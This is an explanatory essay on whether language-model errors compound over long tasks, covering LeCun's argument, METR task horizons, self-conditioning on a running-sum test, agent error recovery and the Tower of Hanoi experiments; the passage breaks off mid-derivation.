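Razied thought developers could in principle fix this by training on examples of models' mistakes and their corrections. But the dataset would have to be many times larger than the internet, because a model can go wrong in so many ways.

The post replied that a model only needs to correct deviations while they are still small. It also suggested that human language may contain enough of the structure of human thought for a model to learn that structure by imitation, though it called this speculative.

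Another commenter on the thread argued that LeCun is wrong because "inner monologue works". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits Gwern Branwen with this objection. A model that reasons in writing can arrive at a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The chance of a wrong answer can therefore fall after rising, whereas in LeCun's formula it can only rise.

Thinking models have since made this objection stronger. Developers train them to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering because this improves their answers. If every extra token could only add risk, these models would do worse than ones that answered at once.

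A defender of LeCun's argument granted that factual errors need not accumulate, but said that long outputs still drift away from anything in the training data. The probability that the process behind human text would produce a typical n-token text by a model is roughly e^(−nτ) times the probability that it would produce a typical human text of the same length, where τ measures how much the model differs from human writers per token. If τ is 0.01, the ratio is about 1 in 22,000 after 1,000 tokens. The model therefore has to work from inputs that are increasingly unlike its training data.

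The post's author accepted the calculation but not the conclusion, because an improbable text can be sensible. Two competent historians would almost never write the same chapter word for word, but that doesn't make either chapter wrong. The defender's calculation doesn't measure what matters, which is whether each step makes sense given the previous ones.

Razied also retried the chess example with GPT-4. The model had to analyse the board before each move, and it played well until move 25, when it lost track of the pieces and suggested three illegal moves. One game is weak evidence, but Razied said they were now less convinced that language models were doomed.

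Razied's argument applies to models that learn purely by imitation, and a commenter in the same discussion exempted systems that learn from interacting with their environment from it. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, including what happens after its mistakes, which supplies some of the examples that Razied thought nobody could collect. The LessWrong exchange has no data on how well the resulting ability to recover carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

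### When the formula fits a real system

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), computer scientist Brando Miranda accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes the systems people actually run. Miranda is mainly interested in models that work with a verifier, a program that checks their output. One example is the checker for Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. When the checker rejects a step, the system can go back and try another.

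Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the system is either on track or off track. At each step, a system that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. After many steps, the chance that it is on track settles at r/(r + e). If e is 1% and r is 10%, that chance is about 91% after either 300 or 3,000 steps.

In such a system, task length would eventually stop mattering, but only if every error stays repairable. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't undo the mistake. If some errors are permanent, the chance of success still declines exponentially in the long run, at a rate set only by the permanent errors. Miranda proposes to test which model fits better but reports no results.

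A second post, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026, still marked as a draft), calls the formula "a motivation, not a theorem". Miranda hypothesizes that leading AI companies have used more data, computing power and training to reduce the error rate until models can handle the lengths users need. He points out that people had to supervise nearly every step in 2022, but by 2026 agents routinely took many steps in a row, although the basic architecture had not changed.

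This history supports the claim that the architecture did not impose a low limit on how long models can stay coherent. It doesn't show whether models made fewer mistakes or got better at repairing them, since both reduce the rate of lasting errors. Distinguishing the two would require counting the mistakes and repairs within individual runs.

The independence assumption can fail in ways that help or hurt. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors concentrate at a small number of key tokens, where the model makes a real choice, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. If an answer of n tokens has m key tokens with error rate a, and the others have a much lower error rate b, it is correct with probability

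(1 − a)^m (1 − b)^(n − m)

Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other 980 are always right. The model then gets the whole answer right 82% of the time. The success rate for longer answers depends on how the number of key tokens grows with length. If doubling the length doubles the number of key tokens, the success rate still falls exponentially, but far more slowly than if every token had a 1% chance of error.

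Errors can also make later errors more likely. An appendix to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple approximation, in which q is the chance of failure at the first step and c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later steps:

q_t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

If q is 0.1% and c is 0.01, the chance of failure at step 300 is about 2%, twenty times the chance at the start. The paper offers the equation as an intuition and doesn't estimate c from data, so I chose 0.01 only for illustration.

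A formal proof can't settle the debate if it assumes that errors are permanent, because LeCun's critics dispute that assumption for real agents. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which studies how output quality declines with length, assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

### A half-life for agents

METR's results offered a way to compare the argument with data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a formula like LeCun's roughly fits them if minutes of human work take the place of tokens. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used the concept of a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of T succeeds at a task of length t with probability

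S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord called the 50% horizon the agent's half-life. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimate of that ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length roughly four years after they reach 50%.

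Ord drew his curves over METR's chart and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. He called the result suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison. He also took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to complete, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

But a constant hazard could arise without random slips if each extra minute of a task carried the same chance of requiring something the agent can't do at all. Averaged over many tasks, success would fall along the same curve, even though the agent would always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others.

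Repeated attempts at the same tasks can distinguish these explanations. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed on all six attempts at only one task in 64. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, so independent slips can't be the main cause of its failures.

### A hazard rate that falls

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive, gives the success rate at length t as

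S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The parameter λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes with length. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, and at k = 0.6 it falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated February 2026, and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

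METR's own figures also suggest a k below 1. A constant hazard implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues report a factor of four to six, which corresponds to a k between about 0.8 and 0.63. Hamilton also used METR's data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

To compare different values of k, it helps to write the curve in terms of the 50% horizon T:

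S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a 24-hour task has t/T = 2. At k = 1, the agent succeeds 0.5^2 = 25% of the time. At k = 0.6, 2^0.6 is about 1.52, so it succeeds 0.5^1.52, or about 35%, of the time. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3.9 hours at k = 1 and 1.8 hours at k = 0.6.

| For a 50% horizon of 12 hours | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
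| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 34 minutes |
| Success at 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k therefore helps on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and hurts on shorter ones. A user has reason to prefer a low k for a three-week project, where even a small chance of success may be worth having, but not for short tasks that must be done reliably.

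The top row shows why these curves are unreliable far from the 50% point. It is hard to believe that a person who can do half of all 12-hour tasks falls below 99% success on tasks longer than half a second. According to Ord, METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. He concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

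### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

The title of Ord's post describes the hazard as falling during a task, which suggests that agents become less likely to fail as they settle in. METR's data can't show this directly, because METR records whether an agent succeeded at each task, not how its risk of failure changed during the run. The curves compare success on shorter tasks with success on different, longer ones.

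A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if agents never recover from errors. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 60 hours. Within each group the hazard is constant. The agent fails 8.5% of its runs in the first hour. By the start of the 25th hour, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, and the agent fails only 1.4% of all remaining runs during that hour.

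The combined curve has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours and a success rate of 39% at 24 hours. It is much closer to a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 than to a constant-hazard curve, even though the agent, by construction, repaired none of its errors and learned nothing.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and METR's tasks certainly differ in difficulty. GPT-5's results near its horizon are hard to explain otherwise. Nguyen and Fithian found that 20-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 3-minute tasks, which would also make the hazard appear to fall over that range. So a k below 1 is compatible with recovery within a run but is weak evidence for it.

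The same problem affects the comparison with people. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant hazard would predict about 0.4% success at 12 hours, eight times as long, but their actual success rate was above 20%, in line with k = 0.37. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. But METR combined people of different abilities in a single curve, while each AI model has its own. Less able people fail on shorter tasks, so most successes on long tasks belong to more able people, and the hazard appears to fall faster.

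### Whether k reveals a limit of the architecture

Hamilton's estimates of k changed little as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from changes in λ, which lower the hazard at every length. One could conclude that larger models and better training reduce errors but can't teach a model to become more reliable as it works. On this reading, k stays near 0.6 because models have frozen weights, and only a new architecture with continual learning could lower it to the human value.

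I don't think the data support this conclusion. If k mostly reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty, it should be similar for every model, because they all attempted tasks from the same suite. A stable k would then be a property of METR's tasks.

The estimates also can't isolate the effect of the architecture. All the recent models in METR's study are autoregressive and have frozen weights, so the data include no system with continual learning to compare them with. The human value can't serve as that comparison, because people differ from language models in many other ways and METR pooled the human results.

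Individual values of k are also noisy. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was very long while its 80% horizon was only average. Instead, its k was similar to other models' and its λ to people's. Ord was puzzled and suggested there might be too little data on any one model.

Even if the architecture fixed k at 0.6, this would not cause a plateau. With k constant, the horizons at all success rates grow in proportion, so doubling the 50% horizon also doubles the 80% and 99% horizons. To succeed at 80% of 12-hour tasks, the agent in the example would need a 50% horizon of about 79 hours. At the human k of 0.37, it would need about 257 hours, so a more human-like k would make that particular goal harder to reach.

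To find out whether agents recover from errors or learn during a run, researchers would need tasks they can lengthen without making any step harder. They would also need to record each error and whether the agent later repaired it.

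## The running-sum test and the effect of a model's own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that they could lengthen without making any step harder. The model keeps a running total, adding one small number at a time.

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). Other researchers had taken failures on long but simple puzzles as evidence that language models can't reason. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models often had the right plan but made mistakes while following it. In their task, the prompt supplies the plan and all the knowledge the model needs, so only execution can go wrong.

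### Three turns by hand

The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends one or more of these words. The model has to look up their values, add them to its running total and reply with the new total. A step is one lookup and one addition, so a turn with one word is one step.

In the example prompt, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64.

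| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Totals in a run with one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |

In the last column, the model makes an arithmetic mistake at turn 2 and then correctly subtracts 64 from the wrong total. Sinha and colleagues measure accuracy in two ways. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so turn 3 counts as correct. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to that point, so this run counts as failed from turn 2 onwards. The horizon is the first step at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50%.

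Without turn accuracy, a single mistake would make every later total look wrong, and nobody could tell whether the model was still making new mistakes.

### Near-perfect steps and short runs

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, running each 100 times with one word per turn. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

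If a model has constant accuracy and a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, it is right about 95.5% of the time on each turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first steps looked almost the same. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress seems to have stopped on a short test, while the length of task a model can complete is still growing.

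Models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they did each task separately. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to add them to a running total, accuracy declined slowly but stayed well above that of the full task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty comes from updating the total while also looking up words.

Some of the errors were formatting failures, which affected around a tenth of samples. The rate was higher for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote its working, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the answer should go. Sinha and colleagues counted this as an error because the experiment forbade written working. They found that formatting was not the main source of errors, but counting these failures probably makes the models' arithmetic look somewhat worse than it was.

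### Rewriting the history

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the context or the mistakes that accumulated in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They set the share of wrong answers and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

If every earlier answer is correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the context. If accuracy at the same length drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes must be the cause.

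Both causes mattered. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the decline was smaller in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 on a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this tendency self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when the context contains its own earlier mistakes, and they found that making the model larger did not remove it.

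Self-conditioning differs from carrying an old mistake forward. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B had to number each of 400 records with thinking turned off, and it made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then replaced one number in the model's history with a number ten too high, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from there. Each of those later turns was correct under the definition of turn accuracy. Repeating the right number before every message corrected the count within two steps in all 20 runs.

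Carried-forward mistakes are also common in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data-analysis sessions. The largest category of long-horizon errors is turns that are correct in themselves but start from a wrong earlier result. One mistake can therefore spoil a long project even without self-conditioning.

### A cost of learning from context

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning have the same origin. The prompt begins with worked examples, and the model does well at the task partly because it continues their pattern. Its own earlier answers are part of the same context, so if many of them are wrong, the most likely continuation is another wrong answer. Larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation, which may explain why size doesn't help with self-conditioning.

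These models got worse at a repetitive task when their context contained mistakes, whereas people usually improve with practice. This qualifies the March 2025 hope that in-context learning would help models complete longer tasks, because models can also learn bad habits from their context.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found a similar drop in performance on other tasks. They put one or more wrong answers into a conversation, then asked the model to solve the same problem again. In their tests of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mistakes in the context lowered performance by 38% on maths and 40% on coding. Performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The models often just repeated the wrong answer, but this can't fully explain the drop on the running sum, where each turn normally needs a new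 total.

### What self-conditioning can't explain

Self-conditioning doesn't explain Qwen3-32B's short horizon, because task accuracy counts a run as failed from its first mistake onwards, and until then the run's history contains no mistakes to learn from. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes further ones more likely, which matters on tasks where an agent could still repair the damage.

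A run can also become more error-prone before anything has gone wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the chance of an error at step d, given a correct history, as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ sets how quickly attention to earlier results decays, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use those results reliably. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and reaches 2% at step 100. The chance of a perfect run of 100 steps is 22%, compared with 37% if the rate had stayed at 1%. For 300 steps, it is about 0.05% instead of 5%. The paper's measurements only go up to 60 steps, where the rising error rate had a modest effect. The paper also reports that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, which is consistent with the findings of Sinha and colleagues.

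Serval's records are a further test, because the model also had to recognise records it had already seen. Its error rate on this rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, although this left just five late errors on each of two machines. But the later steps were harder, because some repeats came from 150 or 300 steps back and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. The model missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps back no more often late in the run than earlier.

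### Why thinking removed the effect

With Qwen3's thinking mode switched on, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the model to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Or the model may have been less affected by its history because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so that it worked on each turn afresh. They found that the model's reasoning didn't refer to its earlier answers. If the model did work afresh, it presumably added up all the words again from the start, and so avoided its old mistakes without learning to handle them.

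A test with Gemma 3 doesn't settle the question. These models can reason in writing if prompted to, but they stopped when Sinha and colleagues removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. They still self-conditioned when the researchers left artificial reasoning in the history. Gemma 3 differs from Qwen3's thinking mode in both its training and what its history contained, so either difference could explain the result.

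Hiding earlier turns helped models that answered without reasoning first. Gemma 3 12B, for example, stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the last total contains all the history the model needs. It could fail for an agent repairing software, which may need a result from hundreds of actions ago.

Asking the models to check their own work helped less. Gemma 3 did better at first, but the checks filled its context window and its accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) similarly finds that models routinely miss the same errors in their own reasoning that they confidently repair in outside text.

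In experiments by Nam and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable answers didn't protect models from mistakes in the context. When the researchers added synthetic mistakes to the training conversations, models performed 43% to 60% better in bad contexts than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that models need practice at recovering, as Razied had argued, but that developers can generate the practice material. Mistakes also misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of thinking, so a little thinking may not be enough to prevent the problem.

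### When a model needs its earlier reasoning

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, report a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing old reasoning helps. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight thinking model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The computation takes 64 rounds and 196 tool calls. In the simpler version of the test, ordinary software did the arithmetic, while the model had to make the calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. A single wrong digit would make the final code wrong.

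On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs never produced one, though some of these were development runs that Pai and Xian had aborted. The success rate was therefore 62% for completed runs but only 20% for all runs. A 62% success rate would require a constant accuracy of about 99.75% per call. Even 20% would be hard to reach if the model made a mistake on about one call in twenty, as Qwen3-32B did in the running sum.

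gpt-oss-120b needed its own reasoning from earlier turns. When the software removed it, runs collapsed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help. The contrast with Qwen3 may be due to the different tasks. A model can rebuild a running sum from the words in its context, but it could hardly redo 40 rounds of MD5 within one turn's reasoning. The result also depends on the format gpt-oss-120b uses for its earlier reasoning, so it may not hold for other models.

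Some of the failures were systematic. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of the successful runs had this gap. LeCun's formula treats errors as independent, but a tendency to skip the same eight rounds would persist even if the model rarely miscopied a number.

### How many steps fit into one turn

Sinha and colleagues also tested how much a model can do before it has to answer. They gave it a list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

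Without written reasoning, even the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion), failed on lists of more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, handled lists of more than 100 words. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, and written reasoning lets it store a subtotal and continue from there. Taking a majority vote over many short answers helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly, even when the answers used as many tokens in total as one chain of reasoning.

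| Thinking model | Words added up at 80% accuracy | Constant accuracy per step that would give this result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list is five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's, although the implied accuracies differ by only 0.04 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the table shows the state of the art in September 2025.

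The counts are also approximate, because Sinha and colleagues ran the leading models only 20 to 50 times to save money. Getting 16 correct answers in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. This uncertainty matters little for the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could easily reverse the order of Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4.

A model could also learn to add many of the numbers in parallel, which would raise its score without making it better at long chains of steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which computer scientists generally believe can't be parallelised to the same extent. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. Thinking helped a great deal, as it had with addition. The 15-turn result doesn't have this problem, because the words arrive one turn at a time.

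The step counts don't translate into time on other work. If a person needs five seconds per word, adding up 2,176 words takes about three hours, whereas METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 on software tasks was 25 minutes. Within the running-sum task, performance depended on turn size as well as the number of steps. For the same total number of words, Qwen3-32B did worse when the words came in many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized turns.

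### Mistakes in real agent runs

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that another team had annotated from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop).

These figures are based on manual labels, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective. They searched the annotations for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. But an agent can repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do, and it might have made the same mistake with no mistakes in its history. Only an experiment that changes the history can show whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

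Execution seems to be a large part of the problem. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 45.1% of 6,967 classified mistakes involved carrying out actions, such as using invalid commands or wrong options. Only 35% of these execution mistakes were original faults. The rest followed from earlier mistakes, some of which may have been in planning.

The running-sum test also counts a run as failed even if the model later returns to the right total. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated computers and websites, and found that the agents repaired 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The agents repaired 55% of their errors on general computer tasks and 33% on web tasks. A formula that treats every error as permanent would greatly underestimate how well these agents perform.

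Duan and colleagues also report that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from a later error of the same type. If so, this would be useful in-context learning from mistakes, the opposite of self-conditioning. But they did not test this by changing the agents' histories, so an agent that recovered twice may just have met two easy errors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bleaker picture, based on 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. No response in any of the runs removed the error. The sample leaves out runs that agents rescued, so it makes recovery look rarer than it is. Another limitation is that a language model did the labelling.

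If old mistakes cause new ones, a natural remedy is to remove them from the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, point out that the experiments on self-conditioning had no outside environment. Correcting the text of a running sum also corrects the total, but when an agent has put an error into a file or a database, cleaning the history leaves it there.

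They tested this with a benchmark in which agents look up values and enter them into a grid. They saved 319 runs at a point where an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run from four versions of its history, all with the same wrong value still in the grid. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that were correct at the end.

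| History given to the model | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original history | 50% |
| History altered to show the right value already entered | 44% |
| Original history with a note containing no useful information | 51% |
| Original history with a note giving the error and the right value | 66% |

The altered history contained the right value and no visible mistake, yet the models did worse with it than with the original. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that the models may have used the history to work out what remained to be done, and so had no reason to return to an entry that seemed finished. The models did much better with the useful note, but it differed from the altered history in several other ways, including who seemed to have written it. Some of the difference may also reflect repairs that the models had no steps left to make, since 71% of the runs used up their limit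 of 24 steps.

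## The Tower of Hanoi, from early failure to a million correct moves

The running-sum test was partly a response to a dispute about puzzles. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that thinking models failed at the Tower of Hanoi once it had more than about eight disks. Five months later, another team solved it with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They used a small, non-thinking model and made a separate call to it for every move.

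### Why each disk doubles the work

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can't move until the other n − 1 disks are all on the spare peg. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, the player needs M(n − 1) moves to clear the way, one to move the largest disk, and another M(n − 1) to put the rest back on top of it:

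M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

A puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so one disk takes 1 move, two take 3, and three take 7. Researchers can make the puzzle much longer by adding disks, without changing its rules.

### Apple's experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. They also tested Claude without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, the non-thinking counterpart of R1. Each model had to write the whole list of moves in one answer, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed 25 answers for each size of puzzle. A program played through the moves and failed the attempt if any move was illegal or the stack didn't reach the third peg. The solution didn't have to be the shortest.

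With thinking on, Claude was nearly perfect at five disks. The thinking models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 18.2% at eight to near zero at nine. The first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models' reasoning doesn't generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

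The collapse looks sudden partly because the task grows much faster than the number of disks. If DeepSeek-R1 were equally accurate on every move, its 18.2% success rate at eight disks would require about 99.33% accuracy per move. The table shows the success rates that the same accuracy would produce with other numbers of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|
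| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically none |

A model with this accuracy would go from solving most puzzles to almost none after adding a few disks, even if it never got worse at choosing a move. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests pattern matching. But their own formula for Hanoi with n disks raises the accuracy per move to the power 2^n − 1, which produces an abrupt collapse at any constant accuracy below 100%.

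Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain this difference, because the first mistake should then have come at about the same point in both puzzles.

### Which objections hold for Hanoi

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the design of the experiment. A written move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. The objection is right for 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed sizes above 12. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well below the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. In a separate replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping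 early may explain incomplete lists, but not wrong moves near the beginning.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the output limit causes the collapse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached, so no answer had to be long. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, so the output limit can't be the main cause of the collapse at that size.

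Lawsen's most damaging objection is about River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river with limits on who may be together. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple had counted those versions as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and noted that models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The Hanoi results are unaffected. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably take 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves with a boat for four, though it did much worse with five pairs and a boat for three. So the Hanoi failures don't show a general limit of 100 or 200 moves.

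Lawsen also argued that Apple had mistaken poor execution for poor reasoning. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, their programs were nearly always correct, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. Lawsen's test weakens the claim that the models lacked a method, but it doesn't test coherence over many moves, because the model writes one short function and the computer makes the 32,767 moves.

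### One call for every move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the rules, the current position of all 20 disks, the previous move and a two-part procedure:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

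With two disks, for example, the smaller disk goes to the second peg, the larger disk goes to the third, and the smaller disk follows it. The procedure works for any even number of disks.

The model replied with a move and the resulting position, and the harness put both into the next prompt. The prompt contained no earlier history of the run. As Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate per move stayed about the same. Small non-thinking models did about as well as more advanced thinking models.

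Meyerson's procedure is easier to follow than Apple's because it requires only the position and the last move. The recursive algorithm Apple supplied requires the model to keep track of which part of the stack it is moving and why. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't isolate the effect of making a separate call for each move. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the same strategy in every condition. On Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, one call per move generally worked better than writing the whole solution in one answer, so splitting up the task seems to help.

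### How voting removes errors

A model called once per move would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves, even at 99.9% accuracy. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled answers for each move until one was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, k.

Suppose each call is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. If every right vote became wrong and every wrong vote became right, the wrong answer would win by the same margin. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every winning sequence, so the chance that the right answer wins is

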